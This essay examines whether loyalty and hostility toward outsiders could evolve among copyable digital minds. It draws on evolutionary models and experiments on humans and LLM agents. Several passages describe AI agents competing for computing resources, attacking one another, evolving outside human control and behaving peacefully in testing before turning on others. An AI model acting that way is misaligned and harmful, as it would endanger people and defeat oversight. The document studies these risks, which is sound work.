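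Group loyalty may not depend on having a human brain. Worker ants, whose brains are very different from ours, spend their lives serving a colony and never have offspring. If competition between groups can produce loyalty in both humans and ants, it might do the same in emulations, brain-inspired minds and language-model agents, provided that they can be copied and some are copied more than others.

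### Natural selection among programs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AIs will evolve. He says natural selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three. Agents will vary because armies and companies will want different ones. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers will build new versions from old ones and imitate their competitors. Agents that perform well will spread faster because customers will adopt more of them and drop those that perform badly. Human generations take decades, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AIs could pass in minutes.

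Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The less scrupulous agents have more options, so they will generally do better and spread. He calls this selfishness, by which he means behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions that kill other males' cubs aren't malicious, but they leave more offspring than lions that care for all cubs.

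In a brief discussion of groups, Hendrycks writes that group selection, in which more cooperative groups outcompete others, promotes "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness." Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. He treats AIs as one group and humans as the other, because AIs would resemble one another far more than they resemble us. But by the same reasoning, AIs could split into opposing groups, since copies of the same AI resemble each other more than they resemble other AIs. Hendrycks doesn't predict rival lineages, but he warns that arms races could lock AIs in perpetual conflict.

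### When helping one's own group pays

Whether loyalty would spread depends on how much it reduces a mind's own reproduction, how much it helps others, and how the loyal minds are distributed among groups. Imagine two groups of 100 individuals, some of whom are helpers. Each helper gives up *c* offspring, or copies, to produce a benefit of *b* offspring, which all members of the group share equally. Within either group, a helper has exactly *c* fewer offspring than a non-helper, because both receive the same help. Helping can therefore spread only if helpers tend to have more helpers around them than non-helpers do.

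Suppose that 64 members of one group are helpers, but only 36 members of the other. The average helper then belongs to a group in which about 54 percent of members help, and the average non-helper to one in which about 46 percent do. The difference is about 0.08. It equals a quantity called F, the share of all heritable variation that lies between groups instead of within them. The average helper receives F times *b* more than the average non-helper and pays *c*, so helping spreads if

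F × *b* > *c*

If *c* is 1 and *b* is 10, the average helper receives 5.4, gives up 1, and ends up with 4.4. The average non-helper keeps all of the 4.6 it receives, so helping dies out. If *b* is 15 instead, the helper ends up with 7.1 and the non-helper with 6.9, so helping spreads.

The inequality also follows from the Price equation, which biologists use to separate competition between groups from competition within them. Let *V* be the variation in helping between groups and *W* the average variation within them. Groups with more helpers grow faster, at a rate that depends on *b* − *c*, but helpers lose *c* relative to their neighbors. The change in the overall share of helpers is therefore

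*V*(*b* − *c*) − *Wc*

This is positive when *Vb* is greater than (*V* + *W*)*c*. Dividing both sides by *V* + *W* gives F × *b* > *c*, because F is *V* / (*V* + *W*).

Samuel Bowles, one of the two economists behind the usual definition of parochial altruism, collected 13 genetic estimates of F from recent hunter-gatherer populations in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (2006). Their median was 0.076 and their mean 0.081. At an F of 0.08, the benefit of helping must be more than 12.5 times its cost, and Bowles notes in his supplement that it would have to be over ten times the cost for most of the groups. The estimates varied widely. Among !Kung communities in southern Africa, F was only 0.007, so the benefit would have to be more than 140 times the cost. Among native Siberian populations, F was 0.170, and six times the cost would be enough.

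These conditions are hard to meet, and they do not by themselves explain why humans are unusually cooperative. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* cites a finding by Langergraber and colleagues that F is about as high in chimpanzees as in humans. Bowles gives more weight to human customs, such as sharing food beyond the family, that reduce what a helper loses.

Groups of people differ more in what they learn than in their genes. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, concluded that selection between large groups is more plausible for cultural traits than for genetic ones. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports F, the share of variation that lies between groups, for 49 cultural traits. Its average values for pairs of ethnolinguistic groups are between 0.087 and 0.215.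 At those values, for selection between groups to favor helping, its benefit would have to be only about 5 to 11 times the helper's loss. These learned differences matter for digital minds because a copy can inherit everything its original has learned.

Copying could make the condition much easier to meet. If one group is all Johns, who all help, and another is all Marys, who never do, all the variation is between the groups and F is 1. The benefit then only has to exceed the cost, so an hour of John's work would be worthwhile if it saved the other Johns 61 minutes in total.

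The Johns and Marys are an illustration, not an estimate for any real population. F depends on how minds are sorted into groups, so perfect copying doesn't guarantee a high F. If two firms each employ 50 Johns and 50 Marys, F is 0. A John who helps all his coworkers equally then helps Marys as much as Johns, and his generosity will die out unless he can recognize other Johns and favor them. Employers who choose the best mind for each job might create many teams like these.

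### From loyalty to hostility

Loyalty of this kind need not harm anybody. The Johns could grow faster than the Marys through better teamwork, and if there were plenty of spare computers, both lineages could grow. Hostility arises only when groups compete for something scarce.

Scarcity also affects when loyalty is an advantage. The inequality assumes that a helpful group can turn its advantage into additional members. Bowles's main model instead assumes that all the land is occupied, so a group can grow only by gaining territory. Suppose the Johns have a thousand servers, each of which can run one John. However much they help one another, they can't run more than a thousand Johns. A John who copies himself must displace another John, so competition within the group cancels the advantage of helping. Helping can then spread only if it lets the Johns gain servers from the Marys or keep the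 Marys from taking theirs.

In Bowles's model, groups occasionally face contests, and the groups that survive replace those that fail. His main estimates imply that a decisive contest occurs once every seven generations and that people share two-thirds of what they obtain. Under those conditions, a form of help that reduced the helper's reproductive success by 5 percent could still spread. Bowles counts as contests both wars and environmental disasters that some groups survive and others don't. Similarly, the Johns might gain servers without attacking the Marys, by outbidding them or doing better work for the servers' owner. Attacking would have an advantage only if it took fewer resources or worked better than these peaceful methods, as it might where property rights were weak.

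Digital minds may have many resources to compete for. In 2026, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, extended the evolutionary argument and asked when AI systems could begin to evolve outside human control. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the researchers' warning that AI systems and humans already share energy, computing power and data, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Two self-replicating lineages would have the same reason to compete with each other.

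The kind of competition matters as well as its intensity. In the simulations in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents that had to compete for survival attacked one another in 9 to 14 percent of their actions, even under moderate pressure. When all the agents survived and competed for mates instead, they never attacked one another. This is weak evidence about "any copyable minds" because the agents acted as individuals, not groups, and had learned from human text, which contains a lot about when people fight and when they court.

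### Experiments with evolving agents

Researchers have also let populations of language-model agents change over several generations. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which agents played a donor game, where a player can give up resources to benefit another. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who used the advice to write their own strategies. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly, and those built on GPT-4o ended up refusing to help one another.

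Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that the same rules produced generosity in one population and mutual refusal in another. Competition did not override what the agents were like at the start, which counts against the claim that a mind's origin hardly matters. But each population used a single model and had no rival group, so the experiment couldn't test for factions. It also couldn't rule out that the newcomers' strategies drifted in one direction for reasons unrelated to success.

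A later experiment included a control for that kind of drift. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. In one market, agents paid fines for wrong answers. In another, they paid nothing for mistakes but paid for every token (a small chunk of text) they produced. The agents never learned the rules or how well they had done.

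Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for text, it fell from 37 to 10 percent, as the surviving prompts came to include instructions to stay silent and show no work. In the control, where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. Random drift therefore can't explain the fall in accuracy in the market that charged for text.

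Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each agent's ancestry. In 8 of the 10 runs where text cost money, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. When agents were removed at random, this never happened, and an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived. The agents never communicated or traded, so they could not help their relatives or harm others. Lineages of software can therefore displace one another quickly without loyalty, hostility, or even awareness that they are competing.

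### Lineages that win and lineages that decay

If one lineage can take over so completely, competition might remove factions instead of creating them. If every mind descended from one John, there would be no Marys to fight, though the copies of John might start fighting each other if they became different enough. The case for lasting factions therefore needs a reason for several lineages to survive. For example, different lineages might excel at different jobs, or rival states might each protect their own lineage.

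Loyalty can also break down inside a group. Suppose somebody edits 10 of 100 loyal Johns so that they accept help but give none, while 100 unhelpful Marys remain in the other group. F is still about 0.82, so helpers as a whole can gain if the benefit of help is more than about 1.2 times what the helper gives up. But each edited John receives as much help as his loyal neighbors and gives up nothing. If the Johns compete with one another to be copied, the freeloaders' share of the lineage will grow every round, and eventually the Johns will give each other little help.

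Resetting the Johns to a saved state, as in Shulman's proposal, would remove the freeloaders. A lineage could also reduce the advantage of freeloading through what Bowles calls reproductive leveling. If members pool two-thirds of what they earn and divide it equally, a helper loses only a third as much relative to his neighbors. An owner who made the same number of copies of each John, regardless of what he earned, would remove the freeloaders' advantage.

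However, because minds can be edited, an owner does not need to wait for selection to produce loyalty. She could add it to every copy in an afternoon, or remove it just as quickly. This makes the evolutionary argument less reliable as a prediction, because even if selection favors loyal lineages for many rounds, the people who control the minds can undo the effect.

### Who decides which minds get copied

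In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks mainly on this control. They compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals. Wolves had to compete for food, whereas breeders selected dogs for pleasing people and did not let those that attacked people reproduce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that developers select AI systems for being useful, which should make them submissive, even sycophantic, rather than domineering.

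Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans choose the goals and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that today's methods belong to the breeder scenario, because people set the benchmarks and decide what to copy at every stage. This is a strong objection to applying Hendrycks's lion example directly to current AI, but it would lose its force if agents could pay for their own computers and copy themselves.

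Even breeders sometimes get traits they did not want. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, a market for cheap answers produced wrong ones, although no rule favored them, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Loyalty to a lineage could spread by the same kind of accident if it came with a trait that customers paid for. Suppose teams of identical copies finished projects sooner because each member put its teammates' requests first. Customers who wanted speed would order more of those teams, and might notice only later that the members put outsiders' requests last.

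Human control may also be partial. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of human and AI populations evolving together under risk. In the model, natural selection can favor a mixture of self-directed behavior and behavior that benefits humans, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone. Human selection might therefore leave some self-directed minds in the population even if most minds served people well.

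Selection can also act on the instructions that users give. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users choose a model and tell it to pursue either collective or selfish aims, and the less successful users imitate the more successful. Agents with selfish instructions cooperated 8 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the model and the game. If selfish instructions gave individual users better results, imitation would spread them, even though a person had chosen each one.

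Domestication also gives outsiders little reassurance. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the example of pit bulls and rottweilers, which breeders selected for aggression toward other animals but not toward their owners. A shipping company could do something similar by repeatedly copying the negotiating agents that won the most from its competitors. The agents might become obedient to the company and ruthless toward everyone else, while remaining under human control. The resulting factions would be based more on who owned the agents than on which agents they were copied from.

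According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. A single authority with that much control could refuse to copy minds that attacked outsiders. But if two hostile governments each had that control over their own digital minds, either could breed partisan soldiers, which would give the other a reason to do the same.

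## Whether loyalty and hostility come together in humans

A copy of a human brain could keep its loyalty and lose its hostility only if people can have one without the other. Suppose a soldier risks his life for his platoon only because he hates the enemy. Engineers who removed the hatred from a copy of him would remove the courage too. But if he would take the same risk to save his platoon from a flood, the engineers might be able to remove the hatred and keep the courage.

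Unlike Tajfel's boys, players in later experiments had real money of their own, which they could keep, spend to help insiders, or spend to hurt outsiders.

### Punishing an outsider's meanness

Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran their 2006 punishment experiments with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. According to *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about the study, the clans were not hostile to each other.

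Each game had three players. Player A received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and chose how much to give to player B, who had nothing. Player C received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 kina to punish A, who lost 3 kina for each kina C spent. Before learning what A had given, C had to say how he would respond to each of the 11 possible gifts, from 0 to 10 kina. The players knew one another's clans but not one another's identities.

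Bernhard and colleagues varied which of the three players shared a clan. In every combination, C tended to punish more when A gave less. But C paid much more to punish a stingy A when the victim, B, came from C's own clan, whichever clan A belonged to. C punished most heavily when A was an outsider who had given little to a member of C's clan.

The A players correctly expected a C from their own clan to be lenient, and they shared less fairly when C was a clan member. Bernhard and colleagues also estimated how much A would have given without any fear of punishment. This voluntary part made up 57 percent of the average gift when A and B belonged to the same clan, but only 20 percent when they did not.

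C's behavior resembles parochial altruism, because C paid to protect a fellow clan member and an outsider lost money. But the outsider had shared unfairly first. A hostile C would also have paid to punish outsiders who shared fairly, and Bernhard and colleagues found no evidence of spite like that. Some players gave money to outsiders, or paid to punish people who treated outsiders badly.

Protectiveness without spite could still start a feud between digital minds. If a John cheated a Mary, the other Johns might let him off lightly while the other Marys punished him severely. Each lineage would think it was being fair and the other was not.

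### How strong the favoritism is

Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many cooperation experiments in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014). On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with insiders than with outsiders, a small to medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person facing an insider will cooperate more than a randomly chosen person facing an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favoritism.

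The effect was 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where one player decides alone how to divide some money, and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings also depend on what the others do. It was also stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one of them did. Expecting something in return would explain this last result, because an insider who doesn't know that the player helping him belongs to his group has no special reason to favor that player. Simple affection for insiders would not explain it, because affection doesn't depend on what the insider knows. Some of what looks like loyalty may therefore be an expectation that insiders will return a favor. Digital minds could learn to expect the same of their own copies without inheriting any special fondness for them, and they could learn to stop favoring them if outsiders proved equally reliable.

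Balliet and colleagues also examined whether the gap came from kindness to insiders or ill will toward outsiders. One way to tell is to compare how people treat each group with how they treat a stranger whose group is unknown. Treating insiders better than the stranger and outsiders the same is favoritism, while treating outsiders worse than the stranger is closer to hostility. The evidence across studies supported favoritism.

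People show a similar bias toward compatriots. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with compatriots, foreigners and partners whose nationality they did not know. Two players do best together in this game if both cooperate, but each does better individually by not cooperating. According to a later article, *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, the bias was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries and similar in size from Sweden to Nigeria. Disease, religion, the rule of law and the quality of government did not account for the differences between countries, although several theories had predicted that they would. Engineers are therefore unlikely to avoid the bias by choosing people from a particular country to scan.

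People can favor their own group without wishing to hurt foreigners. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people were more motivated to trust and cooperate with insiders than to harm outsiders. Concern for reputation made people in all 17 societies cooperate more with both insiders and outsiders.

The same caution applies to a more recent study in Bougainville, a part of Papua New Guinea that had a civil war in the 1990s. In *How Does In-Group Observation Influence Intergroup Cooperation?*, Koch and Kaiser (2025) varied whether participants played with somebody from their own community or another one, and whether an important member of their own group was watching. When nobody was watching, participants were less likely to cooperate with members of other communities. They withheld help, which is much less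 alarming than an attack would be in a place with a recent history of war.

### A game that separates helping from harming

In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer (1999) argued from cross-cultural research and laboratory experiments that people's attachment to their own group is independent of how negatively they feel about other groups. She criticized her field for assuming that the two go together. In her view, much discrimination comes from giving insiders special treatment.

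Brewer also said that the evidence does not support the common belief that groups need conflict with others to hold together, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Hate Other Groups To Love Your Own* (2007). If she is right, leaving spite out of a digital mind would not necessarily weaken its loyalty.

But most experiments on cooperation were poorly suited to testing Brewer's claim, because they gave players no separate way to express hostility. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that did, which they described in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008). It has two groups of three players. Each player has ten tokens and decides separately what to do with each of them. A player can keep a token, put it into a pool that helps the group, or put it into a pool that helps the group by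 the same amount and also harms the other group. The choices have these effects:

| What a player does with one token | Player's own earnings | Each teammate's earnings | Each outsider's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the helping pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harming pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A selfish player keeps all her tokens, because she always loses 1 unit by giving one up. A player who cares about her teammates has a reason to give, since each token she gives earns them 2 units in total. If all three members of a group put all their tokens in the helping pool, each earns 30 units instead of 20.

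The two pools cost her the same and benefit her side equally, so she has a reason to choose the harming pool only if she wants the outsiders to lose money or her own side to have a larger lead. If everybody in both groups chose it, each player would gain 30 units from her own side, lose 30 because of the other, and end up with nothing.

Players put almost everything they gave into the helping pool. This is strong evidence against a general wish to hurt outsiders, because anyone who was already giving could have harmed them at no extra cost. When Halevy and colleagues let some groups talk among themselves before playing, those groups gave more to the helping pool but not to the harming pool, so cooperating more within the group did not make members more aggressive.

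They compared this with an older game that had no helping pool, so players could help their own side only by hurting the other. People still contributed. The new game suggests that many of them were trying to help their teammates and accepted the harm to outsiders because they had no other way to help, though an observer might have taken their contributions for hatred.

Repeated play could have changed the result, since players can take revenge on opponents they meet again. Halevy, Ori Weisel and Bornstein tested this in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" in Repeated Interaction Between Groups* (2012). Over many rounds, players still strongly preferred helping their own group to competing against the other. Conflict between the groups fell significantly when players could help their own group without harming the other.

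### Groups with real rivals

Groups that an experimenter has just created have little reason to hate each other. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, therefore had football fans and supporters of political parties play Halevy's game. Even these participants were mostly reluctant to harm the other side, except when the groups were divided on moral grounds, so that the outsiders stood for something the players thought wrong.

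Weisel and Böhm also devised a version in which nobody could take money from outsiders. Players could help either their own group alone or both groups. In this version, more enmity between the groups did make players less generous to the other side.

In both versions, a player who wants to widen her side's lead can do so by choosing the option that leaves outsiders with less. But people seem to treat taking a rival's money as much worse than refusing to give him any. This reluctance to do harm restrains even people who dislike the other group. A brain-inspired mind that reproduced human dislike of rivals without this reluctance could be more dangerous than a human partisan, even though its designers had added no hostility.

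Peter Kollock's 1998 research on American college fraternities is less reassuring. Members said they would cooperate more with someone from their own fraternity. When the other player was from another university or the campus police, they were much more likely to prefer taking advantage of his cooperation. Some said this was because they disliked or hated the other group. However, the games were hypothetical, so students could sound ruthless without facing any consequences. They would also have gained from the outcome they preferred, whereas players in Halevy's game gained nothing from harming outsiders.

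### When favoritism turns hostile

Competition alone can change how people who are loyal to their group treat outsiders. In *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, Lorenz Goette and colleagues studied 525 Swiss Army officers. The army had assigned the officers to platoons at random, so they had not chosen to be with people like themselves. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could pay to punish other players.

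Without competition between platoons, officers cooperated more with their own platoon and mainly punished people who had not cooperated. When the experimenters added competition, officers cooperated even more within their platoons but also began to punish outsiders who had cooperated, a form of spite that was absent in Papua New Guinea. This is the clearest evidence here that the same change in circumstances can increase both loyalty and hostility.

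Muzafer Sherif's best-known study supports the same conclusion. In 1954 he took 22 boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma and kept them in two groups that at first had no contact. When he had the groups compete for prizes, they insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

But an attempt the year before had failed. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a camp in upstate New York where the boys had made friends before Sherif divided them. They also competed for prizes, and the staff secretly tried to provoke them, but they did not turn on each other and Sherif ended the experiment. With only two camps, nobody can be sure that the friendships made the difference, but they are a plausible reason why competing for scarce prizes does not always create enemies. Two lineages of digital minds that had worked together for years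 might compete for servers much more peacefully than two that had never met.

People can also become hostile because they fear an attack or remember one. In *What Makes People Go to War?* (2016), Robert Böhm, Hannes Rusch and Özgür Gürerk found that defensive motives led people to attack another group, either in retaliation or to prevent an attack they expected. A loyal person who would not otherwise start a fight may still strike first if she thinks the other group is about to attack. If both groups expect an attack, they can end up fighting even though neither wanted to harm the other.

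The effect of actual violence on loyalty is less clear. In *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (2014), Michal Bauer and colleagues gave sharing tasks to more than 1,000 children and adults in Georgia and Sierra Leone. People who had experienced more of a war when they were between about 7 and 20 years old later shared more equally with their own group, but not with outsiders. War seemed to have increased their loyalty for years without a matching change in how they treated outsiders.

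In *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015), Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace measured donations to charities and schools in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian riots. People gave less to both sides during the riots, whereas they should have given more to their own side if conflict had made them more parochially altruistic. Timing may partly explain why this differs from what Bauer and colleagues found, since Silva and Mace measured giving around the time of the violence and Bauer and colleagues measured it later. Still, the results count against any simple rule that an outside threat makes members of a group cooperate more.

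Hostility also depends on whether a group is attacking or defending. For *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (2016), De Dreu and colleagues divided 276 participants into groups of three and assigned each group one of these roles. Each person could spend some money to increase their group's fighting strength. If the attackers were stronger, they took everything the defenders had left; otherwise, both sides kept whatever they had not spent.

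Suppose each player has 20 units, and the attackers spend a total of 15 while the defenders spend a total of 12. The attackers win the defenders' remaining 48 units. If the defenders had spent 15 or more, they would have lost only what they spent. The defenders in the experiment generally spent more and coordinated better than the attackers, and survived about 70 percent of the attacks.

People seem more willing to make sacrifices to protect their group than to enrich it at another's expense. This is encouraging if everybody agrees on who is attacking, but in most real conflicts both sides believe they are defending themselves, so both may fight with a defender's determination. The attackers also had an obvious reason to attack without hatred, since they could win money.

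Favoritism can also cause resentment. In experiments where players could pay to punish one another for favoring their own group, members of the favored group treated the bias as normal and didn't punish it, but members of the other group often did. A lineage that gave all its contracts to its own copies might therefore make enemies without meaning any harm. Those outsiders might then retaliate, which would give the lineage's members a real threat to fear.

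### How far the two can be separated

If loyalty and hostility were a single trait, the people kindest to insiders should also be the most biased against outsiders. Philip Corr and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *An Experiment on Individual "Parochial Altruism"* (2015). They measured how generous and trusting people were toward their own group, and how much less generous and trusting they were toward members of another group. The first measure did not help predict the second, and the two were associated with different personality traits. The second measure could not show whether anyone would have paid to hurt outsiders.

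People who generally care about how others fare seem to be loyal in a less harmful way. In another set of experiments, they favored their own group only when this did not hurt outsiders, while people who mainly cared about their own earnings did so even when it did. An engineer choosing whom to scan could therefore test for generosity toward strangers without assuming that generous people would make disloyal copies.

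In calm conditions, loyalty and hostility are largely separate in humans. Most people favor insiders at least slightly, but few will harm an outsider who has done nothing wrong if they can help their own side in another way. Competition and fear bring loyalty and hostility together, partly by making people angry or suspicious and partly by removing other ways to help their own side. A soldier, for example, may be able to save a comrade only by shooting at an enemy.

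An unedited emulation would therefore probably inherit a readiness for hostility rather than a constant desire for it. It might work well with strangers for years and then turn on them when computing power ran short or a rival lineage attacked. Peaceful behavior during testing would be weak evidence of how it would behave under those conditions, unless the tests included convincing threats and real losses.

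These experiments also cannot show that engineers could remove the hostility and leave the rest intact, because two motives can produce different choices in a game and still depend on the same parts of the brain. Studies of hormones and brain activity provide more direct evidence on whether they do.

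## How the human pattern could have evolved

If people turn on outsiders mainly when their group faces a rival or an attack, a long history of war may be the reason. Groups whose members would die for one another might have beaten less loyal groups and taken their land. Their descendants would have inherited both the loyalty and a readiness to fight neighboring groups. Other explanations don't depend on war. People may favor their own group because its members are more likely to return favors, or because their ancestors did better when they kept track of who was allied with whom.

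For an emulation, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because an emulation would be a copy of a brain that evolution had already shaped. It matters much more for minds that engineers design or train, because each explanation depends on certain conditions, and minds that met those conditions might develop favoritism or hostility even if nothing in them was copied from a human.

### Twenty groups of foragers

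The best-known explanation based on war comes from the simulation in *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war*. Each agent has one gene that makes it altruistic or not and another that makes it parochial or tolerant, which produces the same four types as in the football crowd. All parochial agents are hostile to other groups, but only the parochial altruists fight, because non-altruists won't risk their lives for others.

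Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, list the steps. The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 agents, all of them tolerant non-altruists, so the other types can appear only through mutation. The 26 stand for one generation in a group of about 78 people, or roughly three bands of foragers. Every generation then goes through the same sequence:

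1. Each group meets another group. To find the chance of a peaceful meeting, multiply the tolerant share of one group by the tolerant share of the other. All other meetings are hostile.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore avoid war.
3. The group with more parochial altruists wins the war with a probability of one-half plus half the gap. Otherwise the war is a draw, so the weaker group never wins.
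4. Each fighter on either side has a 14 percent chance of dying, even in a draw. If one side loses, each of its survivors then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap.
5. Children of randomly chosen couples in the winning group take the places of the dead.
6. Within each group, altruists pay to produce a benefit that all members share equally. Agents who end up with more have more children, and each child takes each of its two genes from one parent or the other at random.
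7. A quarter of each group moves away, and migrants from the other groups replace them.

Choi and Bowles ran this sequence for 50,000 generations.

Suppose a Hill group meets a River group. Half of the Hill people and 60 percent of the River people are tolerant, so the chance of a peaceful meeting is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, and the chance of a hostile one is 70 percent. Parochial altruists make up 40 percent of the Hill group but only 10 percent of the River group. The difference is 30 percentage points, so 30 percent of hostile meetings, or 21 percent of all meetings, become wars. The Hill group wins 65 percent of these wars, and the other 35 percent are draws.

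| What happens when the two groups meet | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| They deal with each other peacefully | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| They are hostile but do not fight | 0.7 × 0.7 | 49% |
| They fight and the Hill group wins | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.65 | about 14% |
| They fight to a draw | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.35 | about 7% |

When the Hill group wins, it loses one or two of its ten or so fighters. The River group loses about 20 of its 26 members, because each one who survives the fighting then has a 75 percent chance of being killed. Hill children replace the dead, so most people on the River group's land now carry genes from the group that had more parochial altruists.

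### Why neither trait spreads alone

Altruism and parochialism both lower an agent's payoff relative to the rest of its group. An altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02, but shares that benefit with 25 others and gets back less than 0.001. A parochial agent misses the gains from peaceful contact with other groups. When the Hill and River groups meet peacefully, each tolerant Hill member gains 0.001 from each of the 15 or 16 tolerant River members, or about 0.016 in total. A parochial Hill member gains nothing, so in this case parochialism reduces an agent's payoff more than altruism does.

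In the simulation, a group can grow only by conquering another, which requires agents who are both parochial and altruistic. A group of tolerant altruists is better off than its neighbors but cannot grow because it doesn't conquer them. A group of parochial non-altruists is hostile to other groups and loses the benefits of peace, but none of its members are willing to fight.

A parochial altruist would expect more children if it switched to another type, even after allowing for the greater risk that its group would lose a war. Parochial altruism can spread anyway because most wars are between a group with many parochial altruists and a group with few. The winners' children fill the losers' land, so the benefits of each fighter's sacrifice go mainly to other parochial altruists. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, this sorting came from the pattern of wars, not from a built-in preference for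 an agent's own type or close relatives.

The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15 percent of agents were altruists and about 15 percent were parochial. Only 4 percent were both, and 24 percent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85 percent of agents were altruists and about 85 percent were parochial. Two-thirds were parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Chance occasionally tipped the population from one state into the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

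Wars were most frequent when parochial altruists made up 40 to 70 percent of the population, because groups then differed most in strength. When nearly everyone was a parochial altruist, groups were more evenly matched and fought less. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6 percent of the population in each generation, less than a third of the figure Choi and Bowles accepted for early humans. Larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which reduced the number of parochial altruists.

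Choi and Bowles showed that a genetic predisposition to war, if there is one, could have evolved together with altruism. They did not claim that the two genes in their model exist, and nobody has found them. They also noted that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism.

Digital minds could evolve this way only if groups differed in their share of loyal fighters, and if wars removed many of the losers and let the winners run their own copies on the captured computers. Backups would weaken the process. If the Johns destroyed every server the Marys were using, the Marys could still return at full strength from copies saved elsewhere once somebody rented them new machines. Frequent movement between groups would also weaken the process, as it does in the simulation.

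Copying would remove one obstacle, however. In the simulation, a child of a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist is equally likely to be any of the four types, so reproduction keeps breaking up the combination of altruism and parochialism that wins wars. A John who was both loyal and hostile would pass both traits to every copy.

### How violent the past was

The simulation applies to human evolution only if groups fought often enough for war to affect who left descendants. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) examines 15 archaeological samples and 8 studies of recent hunter-gatherers. On average, war accounted for 14 percent of deaths.

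He then calculated the largest cost, *C*, that an altruistic trait could impose on its bearer and still spread:

*C* = 2*k*λ × (F / (1 − F) + 1/*n*)

Here *k* is the chance that a group faces a decisive war in a given generation, λ measures how much extra altruists improve its chance of winning, F is again the share of genetic variation between groups, and *n* is group size. Since half of the groups in decisive wars lose, Bowles set *k* at twice the share of deaths caused by war.

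Among the Anbara of northern Australia, that share was 4.5 percent, so *k* is 0.09. *F* in the region was 0.04, and Bowles used 26 for *n* and 2 for λ. *C* is therefore 0.36 × (0.042 + 0.038), or about 0.029. This is a large cost, since without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90 percent of a group to 10 percent in only 150 generations. For the more warlike Murngin nearby, *C* was 0.133.

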